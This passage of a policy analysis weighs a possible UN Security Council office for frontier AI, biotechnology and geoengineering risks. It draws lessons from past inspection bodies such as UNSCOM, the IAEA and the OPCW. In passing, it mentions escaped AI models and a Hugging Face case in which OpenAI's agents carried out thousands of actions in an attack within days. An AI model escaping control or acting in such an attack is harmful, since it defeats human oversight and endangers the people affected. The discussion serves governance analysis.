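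Bengio, the only one of the four briefers who does not run an AI company, was the most critical of the industry. He told ambassadors that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but have no convincing technical solutions. He also rejected their claim that competition prevents them from slowing down, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

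Britain and France could pursue their goals without a Council office. Britain promised to seek a single set of global principles and standards, and plans to do much of this work through its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. France wanted an international framework.

The Council has since set up an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which met for the first time on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Six days later, representatives of 85 states took part in Latvia's open debate, as Huế Ngày Nay's *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026) reports. Guterres asked governments to agree on common ways to evaluate frontier AI and on a framework for managing its risks, with independent oversight. But he pointed them to the General Assembly's scientific panel and its yearly dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's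 *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He gave the Council a smaller "special duty" to stop competition over technology from destabilising peace.

### What the United States and China want

The United States opposes any international body with authority over AI, whether or not the Council runs it. In September 2026 Kratsios said that fears about AI were no reason to pause its development or "constrain it with new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He wanted bodies like the Council to share good practice and help countries build their own expertise. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he told members. An office that helped governments understand AI might address that objection if it did not go on to regulate.

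American officials do accept some cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June 2026 that talks with allies continued on joint responses to certain national security threats. The United States also agreed with China in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. Both arrangements let the United States choose its partners and subjects, which would be harder in a UN office.

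China's ambassador, Fu Cong, sounded much more favourable to new institutions. He wanted countries to agree as soon as possible on a system of global governance with institutional mechanisms to protect peace and security, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026). He also called for technical standards and emergency measures, and said large technology companies should accept legal regulation and public oversight. In an apparent reference to the United States, he accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony".

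But a government can support the UN without supporting a Council office. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that in November Fu called the UN the main channel for governing technology and warned against "overstretching the concept of national security". He was probably thinking of American limits on technology exports, but a government could use the same principle to resist inspectors sent by a security body. China also risks little by supporting global rules as long as the United States is certain to block them.

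Russia has distinguished most clearly between regulation under the UN and regulation by the Security Council. In September 2025 its deputy ambassador said Russia favoured wider regulation of AI under the UN, but not by the Council, whose membership he considered too Western. iPress' *США та росія відкинули пропозиції обмежити використання ШІ в озброєнні* adds that he opposed the proposed limits on military AI.

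Any one of these three could veto a powerful office. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report by the Center on International Cooperation on AI and the Council, concludes that the permanent members lack the consensus needed for a new subsidiary body. It instead recommends regular briefings on AI and better use of the Council's existing experts. The report finds that nobody has properly worked out how AI relates to Article 39. The Council could at least ask its new expert group to do this before an emergency forces a hurried decision.

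### The case for a Council office

The Council's main advantage is that it can bind every UN member without each one signing a treaty. A 1999 treaty against the financing of terrorism needed 22 ratifications to take effect, but only four states had ratified it by September 2001. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September, the Council ordered all UN members to make such financing a crime. It could similarly order them to require AI developers to report escaped models, or DNA suppliers to screen their customers. Companies would then find it harder to avoid the rules by moving abroad.

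Even so, a Council order binds governments, which would still have to pass laws that bind their own companies, and some would do this late or badly. The Council's members were also unusually united in 2001. On AI, the country with the most advanced developers rejects global rules, so the Council's power to bind all governments may be of little use.

Supporters can also point out that the Council can meet at short notice, because Article 28 requires every member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times. But the Council can still be slow to decide, as the sixteen weeks of talks on COVID-19 showed. Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents in five days, and that attack would have been over before most ambassadors had received instructions. An office with staff on duty could send warnings without waiting for a vote, but so could an office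 in the Secretariat.

A Council office would probably attract attention, since few other UN bodies could bring together foreign ministers and the heads of rival AI companies. But AI already gets plenty of attention. The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Engineered disease and solar geoengineering would gain more than AI from a place on the Council's agenda.

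### The case against it

The veto protects several of the countries that an office would most need to inspect, including the United States and China for AI, and the United States and Russia for their smallpox stocks. The Council could order an unwilling government in Brazil or Malaysia to admit inspectors, but a permanent member could veto any such order against itself or an ally.

This objection is weaker for engineered disease. A small group could make a germ almost anywhere, and the Council can give orders to the 188 members that have no veto. Permanent members also sometimes accept rules that bind themselves, as they did on terrorism in 2001 and on weapons in 2004, and they may do so again when a danger frightens all five. An office that depended on such moments would need to prepare its proposals in advance.

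The Council's narrow membership is a separate problem. At any given time, 178 of the UN's 193 members have no vote on it, though they can speak in open debates like Latvia's. At the 2025 meeting, Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and an office run by fifteen states would do little to ease such fears.

The elected members have more influence than this suggests, because any seven of the ten can stop a resolution by withholding their votes. The Council could also give the office a larger governing board with members chosen by the General Assembly. The board could approve the office's programme and reports, but only the Council could issue orders based on the office's findings.

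Many developing countries also worry that the Council would treat development as a security issue. They want affordable technology and money to adapt to climate change, while a security body mainly restricts and punishes. For example, a Council rule meant to keep laboratory equipment away from terrorists could also make it harder for a poor country to produce vaccines. India said in the November debate that technological change must not deepen existing inequalities, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026).

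A narrow mandate would meet much of this concern. The Council could deal with AI systems that escape control or help to make weapons, while other bodies handle access to ordinary AI. On climate, it could consider solar geoengineering but not emissions. India's objection to the 2021 draft would be weaker here, because geoengineering has no established negotiating forum for the Council to bypass. But the staff who work on emissions would then have to report to the General Assembly or the parties to the climate treaty, so the combined office would answer to more than one body.

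## Offices the Security Council has already run

The Security Council has set up several offices to inspect, investigate or assess governments. Those with the strongest powers dealt with a single country that had lost a war, while those that cover every country mostly read reports and visit by invitation. To control the three threats, a combined office would have to both watch every country and uncover what some of them want to hide, which no earlier office has managed.

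| Office | Founding resolution | Task | How it gets information | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) | 687, April 1991 | Destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, then monitor the country | Could enter any site in Iraq without notice | Left Iraq in December 1998; the Council replaced it a year later |
| UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) | 1284, December 1999 | Finish UNSCOM's work | Had similar rights | Left Iraq in March 2003; the Council closed it in 2007 |
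| Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED) | 1535, March 2004 | Assess how states carry out the Council's orders on terrorism | Questions governments and visits with their consent | Mandate runs to January 2029 |
| 1540 Committee and its experts | 1540, April 2004 | Help and monitor states' efforts to keep weapons of mass destruction from private groups | Reads states' reports and visits by invitation | Mandate runs to November 2032 |
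| Joint Investigative Mechanism | 2235, August 2015 | Name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria | Relied on voluntary cooperation | Ended in November 2017 after Russian vetoes |

### UNSCOM and Iraq's hidden weapons

Resolution 687 set the terms of the ceasefire after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range over 150 km. UNSCOM was to find and destroy them, then watch for attempts to rebuild them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with the nuclear programme. In May 1991 Iraq agreed that inspectors could go anywhere without notice, interview people, copy documents and send samples abroad, according to the UN's closing account of the commission.

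The inspectors started from what Iraq told them. In its first declaration, on 18 April 1991, the government listed its weapons but denied having a biological weapons programme, according to CNN's *Iraq Weapons Inspections Fast Facts*. Inspectors then visited sites to check the list, and later installed cameras and other equipment to watch factories that could resume making weapons. They also compared Iraq's account with evidence from abroad, such as aerial photographs and foreign companies' sales records.

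The foreign records were crucial in exposing the biological programme. They showed that in 1988 Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, although its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected to Jordan the next month, Iraq admitted that it had also loaded them into bombs and missile warheads. By then the inspectors had been working in the country for four years and had visited the main factory, Al Hakam, which Iraq had described as an animal feed plant. A biotechnology division would often face the same difficulty, because much of the equipment for making vaccines or animal feed can also make weapons.

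In March 1996 the Council required this kind of cross-checking of every country. Under resolution 1051, Iraq had to notify a joint UNSCOM and IAEA unit before it imported certain dual-use goods (those with both peaceful and military uses), and the exporting country had to report the same sale. UN inspectors could then check the goods where Iraq was using them. A shipment that only one side had reported would look suspicious. A similar rule could work for AI chips or machines that make DNA, since a few sellers supply many buyers of both.

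Iraq often broke its promise of free access. In July 1992 it kept inspectors out of its agriculture ministry for about three weeks. Iraq gave way after the Council declared a "material and unacceptable breach" of the ceasefire terms, but the inspectors found signs that someone had removed material in the meantime, according to the UN's chronology. Iraq also rejected the long-term monitoring plan as unlawful and did not accept it until late 1993. In June 1996 it turned away a team the day after the Council demanded immediate access to all sites. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, judged that the Council was responding to such challenges "with diminishing vigor".

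UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and 48 missiles. It cost $25 to 30 million a year in cash, and governments lent aircraft, equipment and experts worth about twice that. The total cost of inspecting one medium-sized country was therefore roughly $75 to 90 million a year at 1990s prices.

UNSCOM's dependence on governments also damaged it. The commission had only about 120 staff in 1997, according to the UN. It borrowed most of its inspectors from governments and relied on American U-2 spy planes. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's eavesdropping equipment to gather its own intelligence about Saddam's security services. Such spying was hard to separate from the search for weapons, because the people who guarded Saddam also hid the weapons. But Iraq had long accused the inspectors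 of spying, and the reports suggested that the accusation was partly true.

The reports came out a few weeks after American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for obstructing inspections. UNSCOM's staff had left just before the bombing, and Iraq refused to let them back in.

### What UNMOVIC found

The Council designed UNMOVIC to be harder for any one government to use. Its inspectors were UN employees (UNMOVIC 2002), and Iraqi oil revenue paid for them. Sixteen commissioners advised its head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, who reported to the Council every three months. Blix accepted intelligence from governments but said he would give none in return. China, France and Russia abstained on the founding resolution, and Iraq ignored it for almost three years.

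Iraq did not let the inspectors in until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. In less than four months they carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. They found a few empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that had flown slightly farther than 150 km in tests. Iraq destroyed about 70 of these missiles under the inspectors' supervision. Blix told the Council that Iraq had still not accounted for large quantities of chemical agents and anthrax from before 1991. He warned members not to assume that these weapons existed, although he could not rule them out. The inspectors left on 18 March 2003, and the invasion began two days later.

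An American-led team then searched Iraq for more than a year. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM who led the final stage of the search, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had abandoned its biological weapons programme by about 1996. Iraq had carried out much of the destruction in secret and kept poor records, so it could not prove what it had done. Over the following years American troops found about 5,000 old chemical munitions, many of them corroded, but no sign of a revived programme.

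UNMOVIC's findings were therefore far more accurate than the intelligence the American and British governments used to argue for war. This made little difference, because the two governments treated the gaps in Iraq's records as evidence of hidden weapons. An AI division could face the same problem if it found no dangerous model at a company that had deleted its logs.

### Offices that cover every country

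Resolution 1540 requires states to guard the materials for weapons of mass destruction, control exports, and outlaw private groups' attempts to acquire such weapons. A committee of all fifteen Council members oversees this work, with support from up to nine experts. The experts help governments draft plans and match those governments with countries that offer money or training, but they have no right to carry out searches.

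By 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members (96%) had sent a first report, although Resolution 1540 only "calls upon" states to do so (UN 1540 Committee, 2025). But a first report can describe steps that a government intends to take and has not yet taken. Only 39 states have submitted voluntary action plans, and the committee and its experts visited four states in the most recent year on record (UN 1540 Committee, 2025).

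Southeast Asia offers a better test, because the resolution requires export controls. Six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the region's main organisation, have passed national laws on them, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The other five may use customs law for some of the same purposes. Still, this is slow progress 22 years after the Council made such controls compulsory, and some governments lack the staff. In 2025 the committee was handling 33 requests for help from 24 states.

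The committee must approve its experts' proposals without objection, so any one member can block them. The United States wants to give the experts more freedom, while Russia insists on strict control, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work. The British government complains in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* that "unwarranted objections" have kept the experts away from regional meetings. In March 2026 the committee had no chair and only six of its nine experts.

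The 1540 system can work with companies. In March 2026 its staff met the delivery company DHL, which explained how it checks shipments and customers against sanctions lists. DHL has since described its methods to officials in Costa Rica. A biotechnology division could cooperate with DNA suppliers in much the same way. But DHL took part voluntarily, and a company with something to hide would probably decline.

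The counter-terrorism directorate, CTED, examines countries more closely. It supports the committee that monitors compliance with the Council's 2001 order against terrorism and its financing. CTED's teams visit a country, question its officials, and compare its laws and practice with what the Council requires. They follow a consistent approach, and other UN bodies are supposed to use their reports to decide what help each country needs.

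The Global Observatory's *CTED’s Mandate Renewal* (2025), by a former CTED staff member, credits the visits with getting different parts of a government to talk to each other, but expresses much more doubt that they change what governments do. Some reports appear long after the visit, if ever, and few people outside the committee can read them. Finland is one of the few countries to have published its own. Companies have almost no access, even though some hold information or tools that would help. In 2021 the Council asked CTED to review the effect of its visits and recommendations, but four years later nobody had released the results.

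The article also reports that the original order on terrorism drew sustained criticism because it had no safeguards for human rights and no expiry date. A Council order against dangerous AI systems would carry a similar danger, because a government could cite it as a reason to monitor its citizens or censor what they say online.

The Council still renewed CTED unanimously in December 2025 and left its tasks unchanged. The only real dispute was over how long to extend it, with the United States wanting a shorter period than the other fourteen members did, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025). CTED keeps most of its findings confidential and cannot punish anyone, so governments have little reason to close it.

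### Naming the culprits in Syria

The Joint Investigative Mechanism had to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria's civil war. A team from the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, was already working out whether particular attacks had involved chemical weapons, but it had no authority to say who was responsible. The Council gave that task to the Mechanism in August 2015 by a unanimous vote, with the support of Russia, Syria's ally.

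The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism could not force anyone to give evidence, and in its last two cases its investigators never saw the scene of the attack. Its *Seventh report* (2017) explains how they still reached conclusions. In September 2016, mortar shells containing sulphur mustard, which blisters the skin, hit the village of Umm Hawsh. Experts worked out that the shells had come from the east or south-east and could fly only one or two kilometres. Islamic State (ISIL) fighters held that side of the village, and the investigators concluded that ISIL had fired them.

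The other case was a sarin attack on the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun, where the nerve agent killed at least 86 people on 4 April 2017. The investigators considered a visit too dangerous, and someone had already filled the crater with concrete. For the two cases they interviewed more than 30 victims and witnesses and had forensic laboratories examine over 250 photographs and videos. Chemists also found that impurities in the sarin matched the Syrian government's old stockpile, from which the OPCW had kept samples. The investigators held the government responsible.

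In all, the Mechanism blamed the government for four attacks and ISIL for two, according to Hart's *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria*. Russia rejected the findings against the government, partly because investigators had not collected the samples from Khan Shaykhun themselves. Hart confirms that the samples did not pass through the OPCW's normal chain of custody, the record of everyone who handles a piece of evidence. This weakened the evidence, but DNA tests linked some samples to survivors whom OPCW staff had interviewed.

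Russia first vetoed the Mechanism's renewal on 24 October 2017, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun came out. It vetoed a second draft on 16 November. The next day Japan proposed a 30-day extension to give members time to discuss changes. Twelve of the fifteen members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it, saying it would accept an extension only if the Council first corrected the Mechanism's "fundamental flaws", as the UN (2017) reports. The mandate ran out at midnight. The Mechanism had been due to take up an earlier sarin attack, near al-Lataminah, next, according to Human Rights Watch's *Syria chemical findings demand accountability* (2017). The OPCW's members later gave their own organisation the power to name culprits, which they could do because no country has a veto there.

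The findings had little effect on the Council even while the Mechanism existed. In February 2017 China and Russia vetoed sanctions based on its earlier reports. Three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase without waiting for an investigation.

### If the party under inspection is a permanent member

Iraq admitted inspectors in 1991 because it had just lost a war and could not sell its oil freely until the Council was satisfied, and in 2002 because it faced an invasion. No Council office could put the United States or China under similar pressure, since either could veto sanctions.

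Permanent members have accepted inspections when they got something in return. Under the START treaties, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, and each side gained as much access as it gave. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how that arrangement broke down after Russia halted inspections in 2022. The United States and China could conceivably make a similar bargain over AI, but they would not need a Council office to do it.

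An office with no end date is harder to close, because any permanent member can veto the resolution closing it. The United States or Britain could have blocked the closure of UNSCOM this way, whereas the Syrian investigation needed regular renewal, which Russia could veto alone. Supporters of a Council office should therefore try to create it without an end date, though any permanent member that expected inspections would presumably insist on one. A long fixed term, like the ten years the Council gave the 1540 Committee in 2022, may be the most they could get.

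Evidence that the suspect does not control would be easier to obtain. Satellites can photograph American and Chinese data centres as easily as Iraqi factories, and sellers of chips or DNA could report their exports under a rule like resolution 1051. But the rule would need the consent of the permanent members whose companies sell these goods. It would also have a large gap, because the leading manufacturer of AI chips is in Taiwan, which is not a UN member.

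Outside evidence may also not be enough. Victims and bystanders could supply much of the proof in Syria, but OpenAI held the decisive logs in the Hugging Face case. An office with no more power than the Syrian investigation could only have asked for them.

The inspectors in Iraq and Syria also had clear rules to enforce. Iraq could not have missiles with a range over 150 km, and nobody may use sarin as a weapon. No international law sets a comparable limit on an AI model's capabilities, so an inspector could examine a model thoroughly and still have no breach to report.

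### If the party is a company

Council orders reach a company only through the government of the country where it operates. The Center on International Cooperation argues that the Council was built to deal with identifiable actors and clear responsibility, whereas AI often involves private companies and systems that outsiders cannot easily observe. An order modelled on resolution 1540 could get around this by requiring governments to make AI developers keep logs. If the record of 1540 is a guide, most governments would report quickly, but many would take decades to pass the necessary laws.

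A permanent member could first veto the order if the company were based there. Even a government that supported the aim might object to inspections on its companies' behalf. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information. An AI company's most valuable secrets include its model, which a thief could copy onto a few disks.

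The United States would also have good reason to fear that foreign inspectors might be spies, since its own agencies reportedly used UNSCOM for spying. UNMOVIC tried to prevent this by employing its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. An AI division would find that harder, because many of the people who understand the most advanced systems work for the companies it would inspect. Borrowing experts from one company to inspect a rival would create the same risk of spying.

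A company or government would be most likely to welcome an investigation if it expected to be cleared. Syria had reported the attack on Umm Hawsh to the OPCW, and the investigators blamed its enemy. A developer falsely accused over a cyberattack might open its logs for the same reason, but one that suspected its own model would be much less likely to do so.

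## Treaty agencies with inspectors, and a treaty without them

Inspectors who work under a treaty do not need the Security Council to renew their mandate. Governments have created two agencies with such inspectors for dangerous technologies, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear material and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. All three arrangements are weaker than the body the United States proposed in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

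### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the General Assembly set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission to work out how the world could use nuclear energy without making bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the plan that American advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, completed that March. The advisers assumed inspections alone would not be enough, so they wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among several countries so no single country would be left with all of them if the system collapsed.

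Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June 1946. He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. This would make inspection easier, according to the text of his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, any such plant in other hands would be "an unambiguous danger signal", and inspectors would not have to guess its owner's intentions.

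Baruch admitted that the line between dangerous and safe activities was not "hard and fast", and he wanted the Authority to keep revising it. The planners had already wrongly counted one activity as safe. They expected to supply countries with "denatured" nuclear fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but Zaidi and Dafoe say such fuel is not technically possible.

The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. Baruch argued that there would be no time for long debates, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that other delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

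Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish its own offenders, and the veto would stay. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called Baruch's plan a way to keep the American monopoly. His charge had some basis, because the plan began with a survey of uranium that would have exposed Soviet secrets before the United States gave up anything.

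The two sides were closer on inspection than on punishment. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Soviet archives to show that Stalin approved a proposal in November 1946 for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Gromyko also accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote. On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to Kihss's *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946). But the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, describes the plan as "a dead letter by early 1947".

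The quarrel over the veto was probably not the main reason for the failure, which Zaidi and Dafoe consider "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. They also doubt that the veto clause was worth fighting over, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war. Similarly, removing the veto for a modern office would make it legal to punish the United States or China over AI, but it would not give other countries a practical way to do so.

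### How the IAEA looks for missing material

The IAEA, founded in 1957, has a much smaller job than Baruch's Authority would have had. Countries own and run their nuclear plants, and its inspectors check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material.

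A government first declares what material it has, where it is and how each plant is designed. The plant's operator then keeps accounts, much as a warehouse would, and the inspectors check whether they balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant started the year with 500 kg of plutonium, received 200 kg and shipped 150 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If inspectors find 546 kg, 4 kg is unaccounted for. Small gaps are normal because material sticks to pipes and measurements are never exact. Inspectors check the operator's figures by weighing containers and sending samples to a laboratory. Between visits, they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

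The IAEA judges a gap in nuclear material accounts against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the figure for plutonium as 8 kg. For uranium, the IAEA counts only uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The threshold is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) and 75 kg in less enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment before use in a bomb. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month if the material is almost ready for use in a weapon, and within a year for low-enriched uranium.

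The 4 kg in the example is half a significant quantity, so it would not by itself suggest a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the limits for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times lower, at roughly 1 kg and 3 kg respectively.

Lower limits would be very hard to apply at the largest plants. If a plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, without any theft. Inspectors at such plants have to rely much more on cameras and their own presence.

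The countries with the most nuclear weapons are inspected the least. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States accept safeguards only at selected facilities, under voluntary agreements. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept them only for particular items. If governments copied this arrangement for AI and exempted the countries that had the technology first, the agency would not inspect the United States or China.

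### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear site. They found the declared material where it should have been. After the 1991 war, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly with large electromagnets of a kind the United States had used in the 1940s. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not visit. Accounting for the declared material could not reveal plants that Iraq had kept secret.

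The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement. Countries that accept it must also declare their uranium mines, nuclear fuel cycle research and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. Most countries have accepted the protocol. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and has applied it only for limited periods.

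### What referral achieved in Iran

Wasil and colleagues recount that an exiled opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations.

The IAEA cannot impose sanctions that bind other countries. Its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states and no vetoes, can report a country to the Security Council, and it referred Iran in February 2006. Over the next four years the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed four rounds of sanctions, with all five permanent members in favour. Iran's stock of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, grew from a few hundred to about 19,000. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept closer inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The referral helped produce this deal, but it took nine years, and much of the pressure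 came from separate American and European sanctions on Iran's banks and oil.

The Iran deal included a way around the veto called "snapback". If a country in the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that resolution, but doing so would bring the sanctions back. The founders of a combined office could use the same device if the Council agreed on the penalties in advance. The permanent members accepted snapback for Iran but would be much less likely to accept it for themselves.

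The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them. By June 2025 it had roughly 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. This contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA could estimate the stock because its inspectors were still measuring it.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Britain, France and Germany then used the snapback, and UN sanctions returned in September, although China and Russia refused to recognise them. In early 2026 inspectors still could not confirm where the enriched uranium was. Governments had received a precise warning through safeguards but could not agree on how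 to use it, and inspectors knew less after the attacks than before.

### The OPCW and the power nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all 193 members and, unlike the NPT, makes no exception for countries that already had the weapons. The OPCW checks that members comply.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to declare their chemical weapons and the factories that made them. They declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched the destruction. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. This is the clearest success of any of these agencies, though it helped that the weapons were old, dangerous to store and of limited military use.

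Members must also declare commercial plants that make or use certain chemicals. The convention lists these chemicals in three groups, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Sarin is in the strictest group, while phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics, is in the third. Inspectors check that a plant matches its declaration and shows no sign of making weapons. Some 5,000 plants are eligible for inspection, and inspectors make about 240 industry visits a year. At that rate the average plant would be inspected about once every 20 years, so the OPCW visits the riskiest plants much more often.

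The convention allows a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site. Any member can request one anywhere in another member's territory, and Wasil and colleagues note that the accused country cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if three quarters of its members, or 31 of 41, vote to do so. The accused country can still delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive, and it can cover sensitive equipment.

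No OPCW member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Wasil and colleagues consider the power to request one crucial to the agency's effectiveness, but there is little direct evidence for that. The threat may deter some cheating. Governments may also be afraid of accusing a country publicly and finding nothing, revealing what their spies know, or facing a challenge in return. When the United States concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, it imposed sanctions and did not request an inspection.

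Syria joined the convention in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its declaration left out part of its programme. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have links to chemical weapons, compared with the 27 the government had declared. A new agency could choose some sites for surprise visits at random, so that a visit would not amount to an accusation.

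### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and now covers almost every country. Each member must ban germ weapons in its own laws, and since 1987 members have been supposed to report each year on their high-containment laboratories, defence research and unusual outbreaks. Many do not, and nobody checks the reports that arrive. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council. Russia first did so in 2022, accusing the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation, with two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions.

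The worst known breach of the Biological Weapons Convention began almost at once. The Soviet Union was one of three governments in charge of the treaty's paperwork, yet its Biopreparat programme employed more than 50,000 people between 1973 and 1991. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when two of its senior scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. Wasil and colleagues report that it produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox and prepared some germs for use in long-range missiles. They blame the lack of verification. Inspectors might well have deterred a programme of that size, but IAEA safeguards failed to uncover secret nuclear work in Iraq and Iran.

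Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections in the 1990s. They spent more than six years on a protocol under which governments would declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It was concerned about trade secrets, and it argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, who could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". Addressing one objection would worsen the other, because inspectors who could enter any laboratory would be more likely to find a weapon but would also see more trade secrets.

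The convention's support unit had three full-time staff in 2024, by Wasil and colleagues' count, and members had agreed in 2022 to add a fourth. The staff handle paperwork and cannot investigate anyone. In 2022 members also set up a working group on strengthening the convention, including its verification. The group decides by consensus and had not reached agreement by the end of 2025, when it was due to finish. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, a striking change from its position in 2001. But AI can only analyse the evidence it is given, so governments would still have to decide what their laboratories must disclose. The next conference to review the treaty is due by the end of 2027.

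### Could the same methods work for AI and biotechnology?

The nuclear and chemical agencies depend on four conditions, and neither AI nor biotechnology meets them all.

| Condition | Nuclear | Chemical | Frontier AI | Biotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scarce physical input | Yes, plutonium and enriched uranium | Partly, certain listed chemicals | Yes for training the largest models, but not for copying them | No, because germs reproduce |
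| Facilities that inspectors can count | Mostly | Mostly | Large data centres only | High-containment laboratories only |
| A clear line between permitted and forbidden use | Partly | Yes for weapons, less so for industry | No | Partly, since it depends on purpose |
| Benefits for joining | Nuclear technology and fuel | Trade in chemicals and technical help | Possibly chips and access to models | Possibly vaccines and equipment |

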